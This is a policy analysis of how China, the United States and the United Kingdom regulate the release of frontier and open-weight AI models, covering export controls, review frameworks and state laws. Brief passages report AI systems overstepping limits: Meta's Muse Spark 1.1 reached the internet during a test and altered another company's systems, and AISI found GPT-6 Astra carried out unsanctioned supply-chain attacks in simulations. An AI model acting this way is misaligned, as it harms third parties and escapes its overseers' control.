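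In August the Jamestown Foundation wrote that Beijing was "converging" on tiered governance, though it acknowledged that the idea was still only under discussion among legal scholars and in official media. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* was more cautious, because no regulation had been published and there were only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable. That caution fitted the evidence better at the time. But by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was already explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a national audience, and state media seldom do that for an idea the government has rejected.

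### The ministry's summer meetings

The reported meetings had begun in June. MOFCOM led them, and the state planning agency took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Gradient Flow, participants discussed foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

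Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to a Reuters report of 7 July that the Jamestown Foundation cites. This reflects a concern about losing valuable technology, rather than about what a criminal in another country might do with a Chinese model. A government that mainly wants to keep its technology would restrict its best models, whereas one that mainly wants to prevent harm would restrict the dangerous ones. The October proposal contains some of each kind of restriction.

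### Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they need a licence to export. In Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to this catalogue, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. They asked for comments by 15 November. The announcement also imposed a duty to register, which took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

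The ministry published a Q&A with a spokesperson alongside the revision, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Of the 40 technologies, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The spokesperson called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and expected companies to remain free to export the vast majority of AI technology.

The prohibited AI items mainly protect Chinese secrets and state systems. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates one item on the draft list as large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most protected category in Chinese data law and covers information that bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy. Another item covers AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs, according to *China adds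 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

The restricted items include models of any size trained on "important data", the next category down. The ministries would also restrict the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and advanced agent systems. The thresholds for agent systems are at least 20 steps per task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools.

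### Three ways for a model to count as restricted

For large models in general, the draft has three alternative tests. A model that meets any one of them is restricted:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations (FLOP) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities are at a "globally leading level", which a note to the list defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

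The compute and parameter tests overlap less than one might expect, because sparse models use only some of their parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter in use per token of training text. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still meet the parameter test. Many of the largest Chinese models are sparse, including K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the parameter threshold.

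A dense model, which uses all of its parameters at every step, can meet the compute test while being far too small for the parameter test. For example, training one with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but outsiders can only estimate how much compute went into training it. Under the temporary registration scheme, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. A company whose model is close to the compute threshold would therefore know much better than the ministry whether the model is above it.

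The ranking test is the most unusual of the three. It could catch a small, cheap model that performs very well, which a test based on size would miss. A model's rank can also fall as competitors release better ones. A model that is ninth in the world in March may be fifteenth by June, so its developer could export it without a licence by waiting. But a developer cannot know during training where the finished model will rank, and the rank may depend on which evaluations count as mainstream. K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for one kind of web programming, and the definition leaves unclear whether a result like that would be enough to meet the test.

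Testers also need access to a model before they can rank it publicly, so a model whose developer publishes the weights on the first day has no public ranking yet. Moonshot offered K3 as a service before it published the weights, which gave testers time to rank it. A company that wanted to avoid the ranking test could publish the weights first, though officials would probably notice if a famous developer tried this.

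The three tests of compute, size and ranking indicate a model's general ability but do not measure how dangerous it is. General ability often brings dangerous abilities with it, so the tests have some use for safety, but they would miss a modest model that someone had specialised for hacking or biology. They are fairly well suited to a government that wants to keep track of its most valuable technology. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, gave Global Times a similar reason, saying that regular updates to the catalogue help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies.

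### Hacking tools

Two of the AI items do address misuse directly. One would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or mutate it, which means rewriting malware so that security software no longer recognises it. The other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the tools could endanger both China and humanity as a whole if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of them.

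This part of the draft goes further than the Chinese rules on public AI services, whose content tests do not mention cyberattacks. It also comes closest to Huang's negative list. It makes sense to treat the two technologies differently, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities and have much less use for new malware.

The items' effect on general-purpose models is less clear. Most strong coding models can write malicious code if someone removes their refusals. If that ability alone made a model prohibited technology, Chinese companies could no longer publish any of their leading models, which would contradict the spokesperson's promise to encourage open source. The ministries more likely mean specialised tools, such as a system built to produce malware automatically. A general model with its safeguards removed can do some of the same work, so this narrower reading would still allow much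 of what worries critics most.

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. The controls would not cover the GLM-5.3 weights already online, because the ministries exclude technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers.

The spokesperson mentioned no similar item for AI models that could help someone make biological weapons. The draft's biomedicine section prohibits exports of certain technology for working with pathogens, on grounds of human health and national biosecurity. But it covers the laboratory technology itself, not chatbots that explain how to use it.

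### Does a first open release count as an export?

The spokesperson's answers show that the announcement covers open-source releases. It excludes only technology that has "already" (已) become public through open source, so a model that nobody has published yet is not exempt. The spokesperson also put the open-sourcing of AI technology first in a list of technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, which means the ministry treats it as an export.

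The spokesperson said the intended procedure would "basically" achieve 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". The same treatment would apply to other activities by Chinese companies, including running their own computing centres abroad, having chips made abroad, doing joint research with foreign resources and helping write international standards.

The ministry draws its main line between providing a service and transferring the technology. The spokesperson said that the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and foreigners send it requests, the model has not moved. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the draft rules would work like this:

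| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | An export that needs a licence |
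| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Outside the controls |

Under this scheme, developers could generally sell access to their models abroad without a licence, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also stressed. The distinction makes sense for safety too, because a developer keeps control of a model it hosts.

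The same logic does not extend to open release, which would get one of the easiest procedures even though it is the kind of export over which the developer keeps least control. If a foreign bank asked a Chinese developer to install a restricted model in the bank's data centre, the ministry would know who the customer was and what it wanted the model for, and could refuse the licence. But if the developer published the weights instead, it would qualify for an automatic licence, and anyone, including the bank, could download the model.

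The simplest explanation is that the government wants open releases to continue and designed the exception for them. The spokesperson gave a similar explanation, describing the aim as an open-source "innovation ecosystem" for AI. Exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help when they serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The organization is based in Shanghai, and 29 countries joined as founding members in July.

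No licence, automatic or otherwise, exists for technology on the prohibited list. A company that had trained a model on core data presumably could not publish it, however harmless the model was. The draft's three tiers resemble Chen's. Most technology could be exported freely, some would need a licence, and some could not be exported. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, described the draft to Global Times as "classified and tiered management". The two schemes differ greatly in the middle tier, where Chen wanted a security assessment before publication and the ministry offers a nearly automatic licence.

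The announcement leaves unclear when an update to a published model needs a fresh licence. If a company trains a published model further, some of the technology in the new version is already public and some is new. Presumably a much stronger successor would need a fresh licence and a minor correction would not, but the ministries have given no test for the cases in between.

### Registration, the part already in force

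The thresholds and licences are still only in the draft, but companies have had to register exports since 16 October. Before exporting a listed technology, a company has to enter the export in the ministry's online system, with details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. Exports already under way on that date must also be registered, so offering a model as a service before October would not excuse a company from registering the weights later.

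The ministries evidently chose these details with commercial contracts in mind. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has no single recipient or destination, and usually charges nothing. None of the main details covers what the model can do, whether anyone has tested it, or how well its safeguards work.

It is also less clear here than in the draft that an open release counts. The announcement lists four situations in which companies must register:

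- they transfer ownership of a technology abroad;
- they license Chinese technology for use abroad;
- ownership or control of the technology passes to a foreign party;
- the ministry expressly tells them to register.

Open release is not among the four, but the second fits it best, because developers usually publish weights with a licence that lets people anywhere use them. At least one company seems to have read it this way. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner.

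The evening before, Yuyuan Tantian had said that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). This wording is surprising, because the announcement only requires a company to submit information, and Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence. If companies believe that they have "obtained rights", the procedure may already work as a form of permission in practice. A Chinese developer would take a considerable risk by publishing a leading model while the ministry was still asking questions about its entry.

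DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering within a week of the announcement. Officials could hardly have seriously evaluated a frontier model's hacking or biological abilities in that time, unless they had begun before registration was required. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what, which the spokesperson named as one of its purposes, along with guarding against potential risks.

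A company would breach the duty by exporting a listed technology without registering it. The announcement sets no specific penalty, so any punishment would have to come from China's general trade laws. A company that had registered could publish a dangerous model without breaching the duty, as long as the model was not prohibited.

Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue when it checked the ministry's pages on 28 October, when more than two weeks of the comment period remained. The ministries could adopt the thresholds unchanged or revise them in response to the companies. They have promised to keep adjusting the catalogue and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A fixed threshold such as 2 trillion parameters may need adjusting soon, because models that only a few companies could train in 2026 may be ordinary a year or two later.

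Start-ups and research institutions abroad that had come to depend on Chinese models were still anxious, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply, though it was not doing so. The draft supports her argument, because the government could later stop a particular release, or a whole class of them, by removing open source from the list of automatic licences, without needing a new AI law. In the summer, Gradient Flow advised businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would come with downloadable weights, and to keep a second supplier in reserve.

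### What the companies have decided for themselves

Some Chinese developers have set their own limits. Z.ai delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks, and DeepSeek requires separate internal approval to publish weights. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though testing would be needed to tell whether the change worked.

No Chinese AI rule requires any of this. A regulator could not punish a company just for breaking its own policy, though the company would be embarrassed and might struggle to justify the decision in court after an accident. The risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai is also voluntary, and developers can follow only parts of it.

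Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Independent testers can test a company's claim that its model has become worse at hacking, but they can't tell whether a committee at DeepSeek seriously considered a release before approving it. MiniMax's statement about registration is easier to trust than most, because a listed company that misleads the stock exchange risks legal trouble.

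Companies also keep models closed for reasons that have little to do with safety. ByteDance has not published the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but offers Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The Jamestown Foundation suggests that this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. A company that withholds a strong model's weights to protect revenue would keep them off the internet as effectively as an export ban, but only while it expects to earn more by selling access.

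## What do American rules require, and how do they treat open models?

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, or to ask permission, before publishing its weights. The federal government runs a voluntary review of the strongest closed models, and officials left out open-weight models when they presented it to companies in August 2026. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state's law lets officials stop a release. The federal government forced two leading models offline in June 2026 using export controls, but these are of little use once a model's weights are public.

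### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The order's provisions on new models are about hacking. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold in a classified benchmark. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

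The definition does not depend on a model's size, its developer's nationality or whether its weights are public. Under the order, the government could therefore review open-weight models. Officials excluded them only in the later framework.

For a developer that takes part, the review has four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
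2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release. An earlier draft of the order had asked for access up to 90 days before release.

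Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the benchmark and design the review. They had to consult several other bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order moved the lead to the security agencies and the Treasury.

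The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

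### Why the order cannot block a release

Under section 3(c), officials cannot use the order to make developers get a licence or any other government approval before they build a new AI model or make it public, which would include putting its weights online. A developer does not violate the order by refusing to submit its model, or by submitting it and then releasing it after learning that officials are alarmed.

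Trump could not have gone much further by executive order alone. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but Congress has not given any agency a general power to license AI models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration had no legal authority to set up even the voluntary process.

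The order does tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies to users of both open and closed models. But prosecutors can act only after someone has committed a crime, and they must be able to identify and reach the culprit.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Of these, the narrow definition soon mattered most for open-weight models.

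In practice, American companies have good reasons to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026) quotes a White House official as insisting that "no such permission is required or granted". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

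OpenAI could agree to such a request because it ran GPT-5.6 on its own servers and could admit customers a few at a time. A company that plans to publish weights could also delay the release, or share the model privately first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it could no longer limit access once the weights were published.

### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials described it at meetings with staff from the main AI companies. The administration did not publish the text, so almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

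Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. Neither term had a clear definition. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns surfaced later.

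During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials asked for versions close to release rather than early ones, and people from several agencies would take part. The developer's employees would also have limited access to the model. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this limit concerns what companies do with models they have not yet released, which many earlier proposals ignored.

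Many groups have tried to get the text of the White House AI framework. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026) and sued on 1 September (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

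Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. National security is a convincing reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help people train models to hack or to hide that ability. It is a much less convincing reason to keep the definition of a covered model secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this distinction to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Hogue-Spears notes that China is more open on this point. Its rules for public AI services are intrusive, but companies can read them and plan ahead.

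### Are Chinese models exempt too?

Reports differ on whether the exemption is limited to American companies' open models. Ramkumar described it as covering open models made by American companies, as did *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Axios reported that it covered open models in general, as did *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, interprets it as including the Chinese models that American start-ups use.

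The disagreement makes no practical difference for a Chinese open-weight model, because in both versions no American official reviews the model under the framework before its release. By Ramkumar's account, the review covers only closed American models, so such a model would be outside it even without an exemption.

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. This exemption limits what officials can do under the framework, but it does not stop them from using other powers, and none of the reports supports reading it as a promise to leave Chinese models alone. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Officials were negotiating any limits on Americans'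 use of Chinese models separately.

The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add powerful ones. Conner was still asking about coverage in October, so the White House had not publicly announced such a change by then. A wider framework would still be voluntary, so a company in Hangzhou or Beijing could ignore it.

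### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The binding American rules for frontier models come from two states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

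| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
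| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Official approval before release | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition is much closer to what worries critics of open-weight models than the 31 content risks in China's national standard,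 and it is broader than the federal order because it includes weapons.

A developer above both thresholds must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model poses such a risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Developers above only the compute threshold have fewer duties. They must publish a shorter report on each new model and still report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office.

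Developers choose their own standards. California does not set a level of danger above which a company may not release a model, but it can penalize a large developer that promises to withhold such a model and then releases it. A company that promises little therefore risks little beyond embarrassment. Legislators in both states had wanted stricter rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban.

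### Do the state laws reach open and foreign models?

Neither law exempts open-weight models. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. A developer can publish a safety framework and risk assessment as easily for an open-weight model as for a closed one.

The duty to report incidents will achieve less for open-weight models, because their developers will probably learn of an attack from the news, if at all. The laws also do little about people who alter a model after its release. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations, but a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that.

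Foreign companies are not exempt either, but many Chinese models may fall below the compute threshold. California and New York set it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Chinese ministries' draft export controls, but leave out the draft's alternative tests for size and ranking. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models are larger, but sparse designs like V3's and efficient training can keep a very capable model below the threshold.

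The revenue test would exempt smaller start-ups from the main duties, but not a company as large as Alibaba. Enforcement would also depend on a company's ties to California. The attorney general has some basis to act against a Chinese company that has an office in the state or sells to customers there. If the company has only uploaded a model to a public website, a court might doubt that it had jurisdiction, and the state would struggle to collect a penalty in China.

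### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national standard in place of state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But the president cannot repeal state laws, so the administration needs courts to strike them down or Congress to override them.

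Congress has been reluctant to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with legislative recommendations that included federal preemption. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) found that the recommendations gave few details and sometimes conflicted with one another. A week later Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported renewed momentum for a federal law, but no agreed way to pass one and emerging divisions among Republicans.

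Several proposals circulated in Congress in 2026. On 18 March, two days before the White House published its recommendations, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft that would write the December order into law, according to *AI federal framework*. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with rules on transparency and security testing, was also circulating by July. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored, would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier models. Nolan described that bill as new in August, when state rules were still the only ones imposing general safety duties on frontier developers.

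If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American law would require even less of open-weight developers than it does now. A federal law that required testing could be considerably stricter than current law, and it might apply to every model offered in the United States.

### How the government suspended Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered those inside because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

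The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Hogue-Spears, the department had barred only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first, for approved American organisations, and then Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

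The department normally uses these powers for goods such as advanced chips, but here it applied them to an online service. After this episode, an American developer can still legally decline a review, but it knows that the government may shut down its product by another route. MacCarthy therefore calls the August framework "voluntary in name only".

The suspension worked because Anthropic held the only usable copies of the models and could switch off access. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on launch day, people in dozens of countries could have saved copies by 12 June. The department's order would have bound Anthropic without affecting those copies.

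### The AI Diffusion rule and published weights

The Commerce Department had already tried to control exports of model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a new export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to most countries if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations.

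*The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the new category excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, evidently because the department saw little point in restricting a model if foreigners could download a better one. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the rule.

American export law has excluded public information since long before AI became an issue. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. This is why a scientist can publish a paper without an export licence even if foreign governments will read it. The awkward result for model weights is that a company needs a licence to send them to a single foreign customer but not to release them to the whole world.

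China's October 2026 draft is stricter on this point than the American rule was, because it would require a developer to get a licence before publishing a listed model's weights for the first time, though the licence would be granted almost automatically.

The American rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The older exclusion for published technology remains, though the department could try to narrow it for future releases.

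American export controls are even less suited to Chinese models. When somebody in Chicago downloads a Beijing company's open model, the technology enters the United States rather than leaving it. The government would need other powers to restrict that, such as its authority over supply chains or over what federal agencies may buy.

### The case for exempting open models

Supporters of the exemption worry most about competition with China. The United States has fewer strong open-weight developers than China, and a review could delay them while their Chinese rivals publish freely. Nolan reports that some people expect the exemption to help companies that trail the leaders. MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign by the newly formed Little Tech Association and the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes its own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration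 seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

The exemption might not help American open developers as much as they hope. Some of them told Nolan that customers could start to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thinks it could help Chinese open-source companies.

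Supporters also argue that controlling one model does little if others can do the same work. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, but the security firms Vidoc and Aisle then got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models in parallel. These results are good evidence that skilled defenders can find known kinds of flaws with cheaper tools. They are weaker evidence about attackers, because finding flaws is easier for a team that already knows which code contains serious ones.

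The US government also lacks leverage over Chinese developers. A voluntary review works on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". The technology writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban on published weights would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download them anyway. This is a strong objection to relying on American law to contain Chinese models, but it does not explain why Meta or Nvidia should be exempt, since the government can regulate both.

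### MacCarthy's case against the exemption

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he thinks Nvidia and its allies "overshot" when they turned a campaign against bans into an exemption from safety checks.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems, because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for this decision to exempt the new model from the checks that its predecessor would face. If anything, the argument is stronger than he makes it, because Meta can fix or withdraw a closed model after a mistake, but not published weights.

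He also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He writes that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by training it further or by training another model on its outputs. This reply is rather weak, because customers can usually retrain a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse. Training another model on its outputs also takes much more work than removing the refusals from a downloaded model.

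Government testers can remove a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do, because a determined attacker would have the model without them. Thirty days of early access would also let hospitals, banks and software companies use the model to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers had it.

MacCarthy compares a ban on models that fail their tests to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments pass even though some people will break them. Most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on cloud services such as Amazon's, and American law can reach those companies. A ban would push the worst models into less visible parts of the internet, where fewer people would find them. It would probably deter casual users and businesses, but a capable criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would still get a copy.

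MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach developers and servers abroad, so he looks to cooperation with China. He wants the United States to require any model sold there, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass its safety tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) makes a similar proposal. Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to submit their models, and American negotiators would have something to offer. The August framework could not impose this requirement even if officials added open-weight models to it, because developers can decline the review. Congress would first have to make testing mandatory.

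## How does the United Kingdom deal with dangerous AI models?

British law does not require developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and no official has the power to hold a release back. The government tests the strongest models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), with their developers' agreement, and uses the results to help British organisations prepare for attacks. Other laws punish people who use AI to break into computers or make abusive images. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in its final stages in Parliament in early December 2026, could give ministers some power over AI developers, though mainly to protect essential services.

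### Existing regulators, each in its own field

In March 2023 the Conservative government chose not to write a general AI law. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. For example, the Information Commissioner deals with personal data, Ofcom deals with online services, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with banks.

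This arrangement covers the use of AI much better than it covers the models. A British bank that uses Alibaba's Qwen to assess loan applications has the same duties to its regulators as one that uses ChatGPT. But no British regulator is responsible for overseeing Moonshot's release of new model weights from Beijing.

### What AISI can and cannot do

The government founded AISI in 2023. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it now has more than 100 technical specialists. AISI is a research body inside government and cannot fine anyone or issue orders.

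Developers give AISI access voluntarily. AISI signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

AISI can publish results that reflect badly on a developer. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. This is fairly good evidence that AISI does not simply flatter the companies it depends on, though outsiders can't tell what it has left unpublished.

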